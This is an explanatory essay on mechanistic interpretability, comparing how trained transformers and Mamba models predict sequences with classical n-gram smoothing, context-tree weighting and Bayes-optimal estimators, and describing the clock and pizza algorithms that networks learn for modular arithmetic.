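In one example string, the last two symbols have occurred together once before, followed by x. At four other earlier positions, only one of the two preceding symbols matches, and at five neither does. Each matching symbol multiplies a position's weight by 10.

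| Matching symbols | Weight per position | Times x followed | Times y followed | Total weight for x | Total weight for y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The probability of x is 111/145, about 0.77. If matches carried no extra weight (w = 1), it would be 3/10, the plain frequency of x. As w grows, the full match outweighs everything else and the probability approaches 1, as in exact counting. Without the full match, it would fall to 11/45, about 0.24.

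Splitting the weights into parts shows why this resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. A half match has weight 10 = 1 + 9, and a full match has weight 100 = 1 + 9 + 9 + 81. We can read the 1 as the weight for being in the string at all, each 9 as the weight for one matching symbol, and the 81 as the extra weight for matching on both. Adding up the parts of each kind turns the estimator into a mixture of three frequencies. In the middle row of the table below, the full match counts twice because both of its symbols match.

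| Symbols that must match | Frequency of x | Mixing weight | Frequency of x without the full match | Mixing weight without the full match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3/10 | 0.07 | 2/9 | 0.20 |
| One | 3/6 | 0.37 | 1/4 | 0.80 |
| Both | 1/1 | 0.56 | no cases | 0 |

Jelinek and Mercer also mixed frequencies from contexts of different lengths, but the induction head differs from their method in two ways:

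- **Weights.** In the simplest form of Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the mixing weights are the same for every context. In the transformer they depend on how many matches the current string contains.
- **Matches.** Jelinek and Mercer shortened a context by dropping its earliest word. The transformer also uses positions where the older symbol matches and the most recent one does not.

The difference in weights is smaller than it looks, since in 1983 Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer had already let the weights vary with how often a context occurred. Using matches with gaps is a clearer departure.

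The circuit can also back off to shorter contexts, as Katz's method does. In the example, removing the full match reduces the longest context's weight to zero, and the shorter contexts take over without any explicit rule. As w grows, the change becomes as abrupt as in Katz's method, though the transformer does not discount its counts as Katz did. The formula also has no equivalent of Kneser–Ney's continuation counts. The estimator is therefore closely related to published methods but identical to none of them. It is still legible, because anyone can use the formula to predict what the circuit will do with a new string.

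### The start token as a pseudo-count

Many transformers place a special start token before the text. In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, this token stands for an equal mixture of all the symbols. If the matching head gives it a weight B, and there are V symbols, every symbol receives an extra B/V, whatever the string contains:

p(m) = (B/V + W(m))/(B + W).

This has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences to the counts. If w is very large and B is V times the weight of a full match, each symbol gets the equivalent of one extra full match. With five symbols and one real match followed by x, the probability of x becomes (1 + 1)/(1 + 5) = 1/3, as under Laplace's rule.

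The experiments used strings of five symbols in which each symbol depends on the previous two. In one task, the researchers drew the next-symbol probabilities for each of the 25 pairs independently, so observing one pair gives no information about another, and add-one smoothing is Bayes-optimal. In the other task, the probabilities were hierarchical. The probabilities after a pair resembled those after its more recent symbol alone, which in turn resembled the overall symbol frequencies. MacKay and Peto had made a similar assumption about words in the 1990s.

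D'Angelo and colleagues compared three kinds of transformer. For the first, they set the weights by hand and trained at most the matching strengths. The second had the same simplified design but learned all its weights. The third was a standard two-layer transformer with a layer of neurons in each block. They measured how much higher each model's loss was than that of a predictor that knew the true probabilities.

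On the independent task, a hand-built model that counted only exact matches did badly on short strings. It came close to the optimum when given a start token, and could also do so without one by using partial matches. Partial matches carry no information about the current pair on this task, but together they act roughly like a constant added to every count. The right matching strength increases with the length of the string. By the paper's approximate formula, each matching symbol should multiply the weight by about 8 in a string of 64 symbols and by about 43 in a string of 500, so that smoothing fades as exact matches accumulate. Trained transformers showed the same behaviour with and without the start token.

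This complicates the comparison with Jelinek and Mercer, who mixed in shorter contexts because those contexts help predict what comes next. On the independent task, a transformer without a start token learned a similar formula because it had no other way to avoid overconfident predictions.

On the hierarchical task, partial matches are informative. The hand-built model had only two trained numbers, a matching strength for the most recent symbol and one for the older symbol, yet it did as well as the fully trained transformers. All three kinds of model clearly beat smoothing by a fixed constant, though that is a weak baseline for this task because it ignores shorter contexts. Training gave the most recent symbol the larger matching strength, which is consistent with how the researchers generated the strings. They could not prove that the learned strengths were the best possible.

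The attention patterns also agreed with the formula. First-layer heads in the trained models, including the standard transformer, fetched the symbols one and two places back. On the independent task with a start token, the matching head attended to exact matches and to the start token. On the hierarchical task, it also gave weight to partial matches, even though a start token was available. The networks therefore used different smoothing methods for different sources, each suited to its source. The mathematical result covers only the simplified two-layer design, and all the strings were artificial.

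### Context-tree weighting

In these processes, the next symbol always depends on the same number of previous symbols. In other sources, that number varies. For example, in a source with the symbols a, b and c, the next symbol might depend only on the last symbol if that is b or c, but on the last two if it is a. We can draw such a rule as a tree whose branches go back through the string only as far as needed. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) gives an example with a three-symbol alphabet, in which the longest context is five symbols long and another, 022, is only three.

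A predictor for an unknown source of this kind has to learn the tree as well as the probabilities. Frans Willems and colleagues published a method for this in 1995, called context-tree weighting, which they had developed for data compression. It averages over all possible trees. For each context s, let E(s) be the probability of the symbols that followed s in the string if a single unknown set of probabilities produced all of them. With three symbols, the method computes

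P(s) = λ × E(s) + (1 − λ) × P(as) × P(bs) × P(cs),

where as means the context s with an a in front of it, and λ is the prior probability that no more context is needed. At the maximum context length, P(s) is simply E(s).

A small example with two symbols shows how the evidence works. The source of the string 0101010 could use either no context or one previous symbol, with equal prior probability. Three 1s and three 0s follow the initial 0. If every set of probabilities is equally likely in advance, the chance of this exact sequence is 1/140 without context and 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 with separate probabilities after 0 and after 1. The hypothesis that context matters therefore gets a weight of (1/16)/(1/16 + 1/140), or about 0.90. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.8 with context and 0.5 without it, so the weighted average is about 0.77.

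With three symbols and contexts up to five symbols long, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ possible trees. Evaluating the formula covers them all but requires visiting only 364 contexts. If the source comes from such a tree, with the assumed prior, the result is Bayes-optimal.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) trained transformers on sources of this size, using strings of 1,536 symbols. A one-layer transformer did little better than predicting from symbol frequencies. Transformers with two or more layers followed context-tree weighting fairly closely throughout the string, with small gains up to four layers. Kneser–Ney, the best method for English n-grams, did poorly here because it mostly predicts from the longest context it allows, which wastes data when a short context is enough.

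Zhou and colleagues also proved that the predictions of context-tree weighting have a form close to Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. Each prediction is a weighted average of the estimates from the last 0, 1, 2 and so on symbols, each smoothed with a small added constant. The weight on each estimate reflects how credible it is that its context length is the right one. Computing the weights requires the actual counts, because seeing a symbol follow a context 3 times out of 4 is weaker evidence than seeing it do so 300 times out of 400.

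Attention outputs averages, so it gives the same answer in both cases. But a transformer can recover a count by combining several averages. For example, if the current symbol makes up 30 percent of a string of 1,000 symbols, and 20 percent of its occurrences followed the same symbol as it does now, the pair has occurred 60 times. The layers of neurons can do this multiplication, which would explain why transformers with attention alone did considerably worse on this task.

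Using these steps, Zhou and colleagues designed a transformer that can essentially carry out context-tree weighting. It needs two more layers than the maximum context length, or seven for these sources, so the trained two-layer models cannot be running this design. To find out what the two-layer models might do instead, the researchers built the attention part of a two-layer network by hand and trained the neurons that followed it. This network performed worse as they removed information about counts. The ordinary two-layer transformer performed most like the versions that had all the counts, but the differences were small.

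The attention maps are consistent with this account. Some heads attended to positions a few places back, as if copying the recent context. In one example, a head in a later layer attended to exactly those positions whose previous three symbols matched the three most recent ones. The trained networks seem to collect the right statistics and combine them by some shortcut. Their outputs come close to a known algorithm's, but nobody has written down the rule that sets the mixing weights in a trained two-layer network.

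### Laplace smoothing in a Mamba model

If training favours certain estimators, they might also appear in networks without attention. Mamba, one such network, processes a text once from beginning to end and keeps a state of fixed size instead of returning to earlier positions. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba models on strings from random Markov chains. A model with one layer closely matched the predictions of Laplace smoothing, or add-constant smoothing in general, while a transformer needed two layers and matched them less closely.

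At each step, a Mamba model multiplies its old state by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a term that depends on the latest few symbols. After training, the multiplier was close to 1, so the state kept almost everything. The added term depended on the last two symbols, so the state could keep a separate tally for each pair. To predict the next symbol, the model used only the tallies for pairs that begin with the current one. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that a simplified Mamba can compute the add-constant formula exactly in this way when each symbol in the source depends on the one before it.

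The convolution, which combines neighbouring symbols, was essential. A model without it failed, while a model that kept it but lost most other features succeeded. For contexts of k symbols, the convolution has to cover k + 1 symbols, because otherwise the model cannot match each symbol to the context it followed. In another test, a special symbol marked the points where the source changed. The trained model set its multiplier to zero at those points, which erased the old tallies.

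Transformers and Mamba can therefore produce nearly the same outputs using different steps, like the two sorting programs. The induction head goes back through the string and averages what it finds, while Mamba keeps a running tally.

Tallies also need much more memory as contexts get longer. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that any network with a fixed-size state needs a state that grows exponentially with k to match the add-constant rule for contexts of k symbols. For 20 binary symbols and an accuracy of 0.1, that is more than a million bits. A Mamba model that predicts well from long contexts must therefore be using something that takes less memory than a complete table of tallies. In 2024, Nived Rajaraman and colleagues described a transformer that handles contexts of k symbols with three layers and a width proportional to k. In 2025, Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues proved in *What One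 Cannot, Two Can* that two layers are enough to represent an induction head for any fixed context length.

### Why log loss favours the Bayes-optimal predictor

Many trained networks end up near a statistical optimum because the training objective rewards it. Suppose each string comes from a coin that produces 1s with probability 0.2 or 0.8, both equally likely beforehand. After a single 1, the odds are four to one that the coin's probability is 0.8. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages the two possibilities, weighted by those odds, and gives another 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

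Among all the strings in training that begin with a 1, 68 percent continue with another 1. A network that always predicts 0.68 at this point has an average loss of about 0.904 bits. A network that bets on the more likely coin and predicts 0.8 has an average loss of about 0.962. In general, if b(y) is the Bayes-optimal probability of the next symbol y and q(y) is the network's, then

expected loss of q = expected loss of b + Σ b(y) × log₂(b(y)/q(y)),

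where the sum runs over all possible next symbols. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Training therefore pushes a network towards the Bayes-optimal predictions without anyone telling it the prior, provided the network is large enough to represent them and the training program can find them.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) used this argument to predict how trained transformers would behave. They trained one small transformer on the two-coin source and another on coins whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. On strings from the two coins, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the two-coin source should beat the Bayes-optimal predictor for the other source by 2.290 bits over 256 predictions. The corresponding transformers differed by 2.293 bits.

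### Four predictions made in advance

Training rewards matching the optimum on ordinary test strings, so Feder and Urbanke devised four further tests, two of which used strings unlike any in training. For each test, they worked out how the Bayes-optimal predictor would behave if it still assumed the training conditions, then measured how the transformer behaved.

**Scrambled labels.** The transformer had trained on 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values. The two values followed separate Markov chains, so a predictor that uses this structure can learn two 8 × 8 tables of probabilities instead of one 64 × 64 table. The researchers then permuted the 64 labels, which destroyed the separation. A predictor that still treats the symbols as the old pairs keeps losing bits, however long the string gets. For one type of source, the calculated limit of this loss was 2.237 bits per symbol. After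 1,024 symbols, the transformer was losing 2.309. Most of this small difference arises because the limit applies to infinitely long strings, and at 1,024 symbols the Bayes-optimal predictor was also above it, at 2.299.

After 256 symbols, the researchers changed the source by replacing the table of probabilities for one of the two values, or for both. Replacing both should add exactly twice as much loss as replacing one. Doubling the extra loss for one replacement gave 0.345 bits, and the transformer's extra loss when both were replaced was 0.350 bits.

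When a symbol appears for the first time, nothing has yet followed it, so a predictor can only use what followed other symbols. In a source where certain successors are more likely after every symbol, the transformer saved 0.793 bits compared with treating all successors as equally likely, and the Bayes-optimal predictor saved 0.799. In a source without this shared pattern, the Bayes-optimal predictor saves nothing, and the transformer saved less than 0.0005 bits.

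Predicting the next symbol by copying what followed the current one last time helps only if the order of the symbols carries information. To measure how much a transformer gained from order, Feder and Urbanke compared it with a matching transformer trained on shuffled strings. On one source with informative order, the gain after 64 symbols was 0.263 bits. A Bayesian predictor with access to the order gained 0.262 bits over one without it. When order carried no information, both comparisons showed a small loss.

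The scrambled labels are especially informative because the transformer failed by the predicted amount. Many good predictors would do well on ordinary strings, but only one that assumes two separate chains would keep losing about 2.3 bits per symbol after the labels changed. The test identifies this assumption but doesn't show how the transformer calculates its predictions. Feder and Urbanke make a similar point about the change of source, where any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show the doubling.

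### Structure that two layers missed

In the hardest task, the researchers replaced each of the 2 × 8 pairs of values with one of 16 labels, and they reassigned the labels for every string. To benefit from the structure, a network had to work out from the string itself which labels belonged together.

Two-layer transformers failed to use the hidden pairs among the 16 labels. After 1,024 symbols, their loss in two runs exceeded that of a predictor given a full description of the source by 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol. A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs has an excess loss of 0.124. Eight-layer transformers had an excess loss of about 0.040, close to the 0.038 of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which assumes that hidden pairs exist.

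The eight-layer models were also wider and had trained on four times as many strings, so depth may not be the only reason. Training a two-layer model on as many strings as the eight-layer ones shrank its gap from the optimum only from 0.105 bits to 0.091, so more training was not enough by itself. Researchers who examined only the two-layer models would have found behaviour close to a simple textbook estimator, but in this case a larger network moved away from that estimator because a better prediction was available.

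The Bayes-optimal predictor calculates how well each of 259,459,200 possible assignments of labels to pairs fits the string, then averages their predictions. An eight-layer transformer cannot go through all of these assignments one by one, so it must reach nearly the same probabilities another way.

Feder and Urbanke suggest, as a hypothesis, that early layers could count what follows each label, middle layers could group labels whose successors show similar patterns, and later layers could estimate the probabilities for the two values separately. They warn that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". Their largest network had only 26 million parameters and no source had more than 64 symbols, yet the network's procedure for the hidden pairs is still unknown. It may be the sequence they propose or an unfamiliar estimator. To find out, someone would have to look for the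 counts and groups in the network's activations and test whether its predictions depend on them.

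## How far n-gram rules describe trained language models, 2023 to 2026

Nobody knows the random process behind ordinary English, so researchers cannot calculate the best possible predictions for it, as they can for artificial strings. They can still count every token sequence in a model's training text and check how closely the model's predictions follow those counts. They can also look inside the model for parts that respond to particular sequences.

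### Choosing a rule for each prediction

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with several hundred counting rules. Each rule uses at most the last seven tokens, and it keeps each token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. The rule then gives each possible next token a probability equal to its relative frequency after the resulting pattern in the training text.

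For the context "the tired dog", a rule that keeps all three words counts what followed "the tired dog". A rule that drops "tired" counts what followed "the dog". A rule that merges "tired" counts what followed "the", then any one token, then "dog", so "the brown dog" and "the old dog" also contribute. The table shows how the three rules might compare with a model's prediction, using invented numbers and only three possible next words.

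| Source of the prediction | slept | barked | ran | Distance from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Keep "tired" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Drop "tired" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Merge "tired" | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that have no token in common. Nguyen's method picks the closest rule, which here is the one that merges "tired", then checks whether the rule and the model have the same most likely next token.

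Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer on Wikipedia. The table below gives the percentage of tokens in new text for which the closest rule agreed with the model.

| Available rules, up to seven tokens | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backoff to the longest recent context found in the training text | 56.7 | 43.9 |
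| Recent context of any length | 65.6 | 52.8 |
| The same, with the option of dropping tokens | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| The same, with the option of dropping or merging tokens | 78.0 | 65.0 |

With a slightly different measure of distance, the best figures rise to 79 and 68 percent. With the full choice of rules, lengthening the context from one token to three raised agreement from 30 to 54 percent on TinyStories and from 24 to 49 percent on Wikipedia.

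Only the backoff rule in the first row makes its prediction without using the model's. In every other row, the method uses the model's prediction to choose a rule for each token. The first two rows both use unbroken stretches of recent text, but backoff must use the longest stretch that occurs in the training text, while the second method uses whichever length fits the model's prediction best. Choosing the length this way adds 8.9 percentage points on both datasets.

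Nguyen therefore calls the result a description of the transformer, not an explanation. An explanation would let us predict which rule the model will resemble in a new context. With enough rules, a description can also be uninformative. If each token in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it with certainty, some rule would agree with the model every time. Nguyen guarded against this by also reporting the distances. With all the rules available, the average distance was 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.47 and 0.60 for backoff. The richer rules fit the model's probabilities better, but on Wikipedia even the closest rule is often a rough match.

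Nguyen found that agreement between separately trained models helps predict when a rule will fit. Five models trained on the same stories in different orders made similar predictions in some contexts and different ones in others. No single rule can be close to five widely different predictions, but where the models agreed, a simple rule based on recent context usually came close to all of them, even if the context was rare in the training text. Agreement was a better guide than how often the context occurred. Nguyen suggests treating the predictions that vary between runs as noise. On that view, some of the disagreement in the table reflects accidents of training and not an undiscovered procedure.

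### N-grams of unlimited length

Seven tokens is an arbitrary limit. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built an n-gram model with no fixed limit on context length. It starts with the whole text so far and drops tokens from the beginning, one at a time, until the remaining string occurs somewhere in the training text. Its next-token probabilities are the relative frequencies of the tokens that followed that string in the training text.

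Unlike Google's "stupid backoff", Infini-gram uses the same context for every candidate token, so its probabilities add up to one without any discounting. It also does no smoothing, so any token that never followed that context gets a probability of zero.

A table of all n-grams of every length would be too large to store. Liu and colleagues instead stored the text with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted in dictionary order by the text that begins there. This places all occurrences of a string next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. Counting a string in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of the string's length.

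Using 360 billion tokens of text, the model gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. Liu and colleagues had first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The longest match was typically about six tokens, not counting the token to predict, and accuracy exceeded 75 percent when the match was 15 tokens or more. For more than half of the test tokens, the matching string had only one continuation in the text, and that continuation was correct 75 percent of the time. The model was good at finishing long words and names, such as "Trinity College", but not at predicting which name would come next.

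To test whether neural models already had this information, the researchers mixed the two kinds of prediction, as in Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. They used one weight for contexts with a single known continuation and another for the rest.

| Neural model | Parameters | Perplexity alone | Perplexity when mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 22.86 | 13.58 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 |
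| GPT-J | 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 5.83 | 5.06 |
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 |

Llama-2 splits text into tokens differently from the other models, so its perplexities can't be compared with theirs. Adding counts from 1.8 trillion tokens lowered the perplexity of the largest Llama-2 model to 3.95, an improvement of about 0.24 bits per token. GPT-J also improved, even though it was trained on the same collection of text that the counts came from, so exact matching provided information that GPT-J had not learned in training.

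The gain from adding an n-gram table shows that large models are not simply n-gram tables themselves, because the two make different mistakes. When Llama-2 gave the correct token a very low probability, the n-gram model was still right more than 20 percent of the time. The n-gram model also made odd mistakes, and in preliminary tests, adding it did not help with writing longer passages and sometimes made them worse.

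### Neurons and attention heads that respond to n-grams

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for parts that store n-gram statistics in the OPT family of transformers, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron a token detector if a group of one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activity and it was active at least 95 percent of the time when one of those tokens appeared.

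The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, all in the lower half of its layers. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". When active, the "weather" detector raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" as next tokens, much like a row in a table of word pairs. It also lowered the score of "weather" itself. More than 80 percent of the detectors similarly lowered the scores of the tokens that activated them. Voita and colleagues suggest that this helps the network replace its record of the current token with a prediction of the next one.

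Larger models had more token detectors, and the results for sequences of two and three tokens followed the same pattern. But a layer of the largest model has more than 35,000 neurons, so 5,351 is a small minority. One OPT model, with 350 million parameters, did not show the pattern. Its designers had put a normalisation step in a different place, which apparently affected how readable the neurons were. Voita and colleagues recorded when neurons were active and read their output weights, but did not switch the detectors off to see how the predictions changed.

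These neurons store facts from the training text, while attention heads can collect n-gram statistics from the prompt, as induction heads do. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, gave transformers several strings from an unfamiliar artificial language and had them generate more. Each language came from a random automaton, a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. In an eight-layer model, heads in the second and third layers attended to the previous token, and a head in the fifth layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent symbols. Akyürek and colleagues call this fifth-layer head an n-gram head.

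They then measured how far the predictions of a 12-layer transformer were from those of other predictors, using the same distance as Nguyen.

| Predictor | Distance from the transformer |
| --- | --- |
| Small network that weights 1-, 2- and 3-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model with backoff | 0.21 |
| Standard algorithm for inferring the hidden automaton | 0.31 |
| True probabilities of the language | 0.36 |

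The transformer behaved more like an n-gram model than like a program that works out the automaton. The model that matched it best, however, was a trained network that receives only n-gram frequencies. That network learned how to weight the frequencies in training, and the match does not give us a formula for the weighting. The transformer may therefore combine these familiar statistics in an unfamiliar way.

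Akyürek and colleagues also built n-gram heads into models of ordinary text. Each head finds earlier occurrences of the last one, two or three tokens and attends equally to every token that followed them. The models had 340 million parameters and trained on seven billion tokens. Replacing two ordinary layers with n-gram heads lowered a transformer's perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82, or 6.7 percent. Two other designs, RetNet and GLA, improved by 4.2 and 2.6 percent. With heads that matched only one token, GLA improved by 0.7 percent. Training had not given these models the full benefit of a mechanism that a programmer can write in a few lines, though they were small and saw little text by current standards.

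Engineers have since built n-gram lookup into much larger models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a module that uses the last few tokens to find entries in a large table and then adjusts them to the current context. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) attributes the design to the Chinese company DeepSeek and explains that ordinary transformers waste computation on simple vocabulary matching. *NGM* (2026) lists several similar designs. If a researcher finds n-gram lookup in such a model, it is there because the designers built it in. The table entries are still learned vectors, not counts, so a researcher can know where the lookup happens without knowing what each entry means.

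### Which n-gram models transformers learn well

A transformer can represent any n-gram model, but it may not learn one from examples. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) generated two kinds of random n-gram model. In the first, every context had its own arbitrary next-symbol probabilities. In the second, a shared formula calculated the probabilities from the symbols in the context, so similar contexts had similar continuations. They trained transformers and older methods on 50,000 strings from each model. The table shows the average extra log loss per string, compared with the true probabilities.

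| n | Symbols | Shared formula | Best counting method | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8 | No | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| 6 | 16 | No | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| 6 | 16 | Yes | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 64 | Yes | 25.7 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 256 | Yes | 89.9 | 34.0 |

With 16 symbols and n = 6, there are more than a million possible contexts. If their probabilities are arbitrary, a learner has to memorise each context separately, and smoothed counts do this far better than a transformer. If the probabilities follow a shared formula, the transformer can apply what it learned from one context to another. It then does slightly worse than counting on small problems and much better on large ones. A simpler neural network that takes only the last n − 1 symbols as input does better still on the problems with a shared formula.

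The transformers of D'Angelo and colleagues did learn to handle arbitrary probabilities, but they only had to count symbols within the current string, whereas those of Svete and colleagues had to store the probabilities in their weights. We should therefore not expect a transformer to reproduce the statistics of its training text as faithfully as a table of counts would. Natural language has much shared structure. For example, "tired" and "sleepy" have similar continuations. A transformer is likely to exploit that structure where a table has too few examples. The experiments used random artificial languages, so they cannot show how much of a real model's behaviour comes from exploiting shared structure.

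### What remains outside the rules in larger models

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used the same weighted sum for every word a model predicted, rather than choosing a rule for each word in hindsight. The sum combined the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They fitted the weights separately for each of 1,418 saved versions of transformers, Mamba models and another recurrent design, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

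The sum explained up to 98 percent of the variance in the log-probabilities that a model gave to words. But it fitted best early in training, when the models relied mostly on word frequency and were still poor predictors. The models then moved from shorter to longer n-grams, and the fit declined. It declined most in the largest models, just as they pulled ahead of the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. After the first steps of training, the three quantities still always explained at least half of the variance. N-grams longer than five words or better measures of meaning might explain some of the rest, but Michaelov and colleagues did not test them.

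Nguyen saw no such decline. Between models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, agreement on Wikipedia rose slightly, from 63.8 to 65.0 percent. The range of sizes was narrower, and Nguyen's method picks a new rule for every token, so it can still match a model that uses its context in more varied ways. A fixed formula is a stricter test because it lacks this flexibility. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, also found a decline when they had transformers complete 3,085 short sentences. The correlation between the models' rankings of next words and those of a 5-gram model fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. The larger models' predictions were closer to the words that people chose. The 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia rather than the models' training text, which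 probably lowers both correlations.

Large models often rely on nearby text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took tokens that models with seven or eight billion parameters had predicted correctly and confidently, then hid all but the most recent text before each one. In 75 to 80 percent of cases, the models made the same prediction from the last 96 tokens or fewer. This does not make the models n-gram tables. The shortest context tested was 32 tokens, while Infini-gram's longest match in hundreds of billions of tokens was typically about six. A model that needs 20 or 30 tokens of context usually cannot be looking up what followed the same string before, because the string has never occurred.

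The share of behaviour outside n-gram rules therefore depends on how strictly we test them. On Wikipedia, the top prediction of Nguyen's model differed from that of the closest rule for 35 percent of tokens, and from that of backoff for 56 percent. These figures and the unexplained half of the variance are not estimates for the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable than the models tested. Nguyen considers it clear that leading models go well beyond such rules, since writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics requires more than matching tokens. Nguyen speculates that these models might apply similar rules to categories of words instead of individual tokens. If so, the hidden word classes that Pereira used on Chomsky's sentence would be a precedent, but someone would still have to find the categories and write down the rules.

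## Arithmetic and regression: first explanations and later revisions, 2022 to 2026

Known procedures are easier to look for in arithmetic than in English. Every problem has one right answer, and people have for centuries known several ways to find it. Researchers have also examined the same few tasks repeatedly since 2022, so we can see how well their first explanations held up.

### A network that adds on a clock

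Modular addition works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 12 if the result is 12 or more. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a one-layer transformer uses a different method.

The researchers trained the transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers on a 113-hour clock. It quickly memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

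The network represents each number as a point on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of its angle. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Two identities from school trigonometry then add the angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B,

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at angles A = 300 degrees and B = 90 degrees. The cosine and sine of A + B are 0.87 and 0.5, the same as those of 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of c. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87, so a small error could change the result.

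Using several circles solves this problem. If a second circle places consecutive numbers five hours apart instead of one, the right answer's neighbours on that circle are 150 degrees away from it and score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives the right answer 2, its neighbours 0, and every other number at most 1. The 113-hour network used five circles, with consecutive numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. These step sizes are its frequencies.

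Nanda and colleagues tested the account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's output scores with a sum of five cosine waves, and the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. They then tracked the frequencies through training and found that the circuit formed gradually while the network still failed on new pairs. Accuracy jumped when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

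*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same waves in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives them for a simple network without attention, and shows that the random starting weights determine which frequencies its neurons learn.

Modular multiplication looked like an exception in 2024, when Hiroki Furuta and colleagues reported that transformers trained on it used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Huu Danh Nguyen's *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to listing the numbers in the wrong order. On a seven-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and a network can do that on a clock. When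 the numbers are ordered by exponent, the pattern of a few frequencies returns, so the procedure that had looked unfamiliar is again the clock.

### The pizza method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs because the weights depend on them. The other gave both numbers the same fixed weight, so its attention could only average them. Both learned the task, but the second model's behavior did not match the clock algorithm.

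Averaging two points on a circle gives their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. The table shows three pairs of numbers that add up to 1 on a twelve-hour clock.

| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Angle after doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 30° |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 | 30° |
| 5 and 8 | 195° | 0.71 | 390°, the same as 30° |

All the midpoints for one answer lie on a single line through the centre. Lines for different answers divide the circle into slices, hence the name "pizza". Doubling the angle brings both ends of the line to the position of the answer. The score for a candidate c is

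|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).

The first factor, which the clock's formula lacks, is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both have their midpoint at the centre, so the method can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A clock with an odd number of hours has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still cause errors. The fixed-attention network got 32.8 percent of sums right with only one of its circles left, and 91.4 percent with three. The network with ordinary attention got 100 percent with three.

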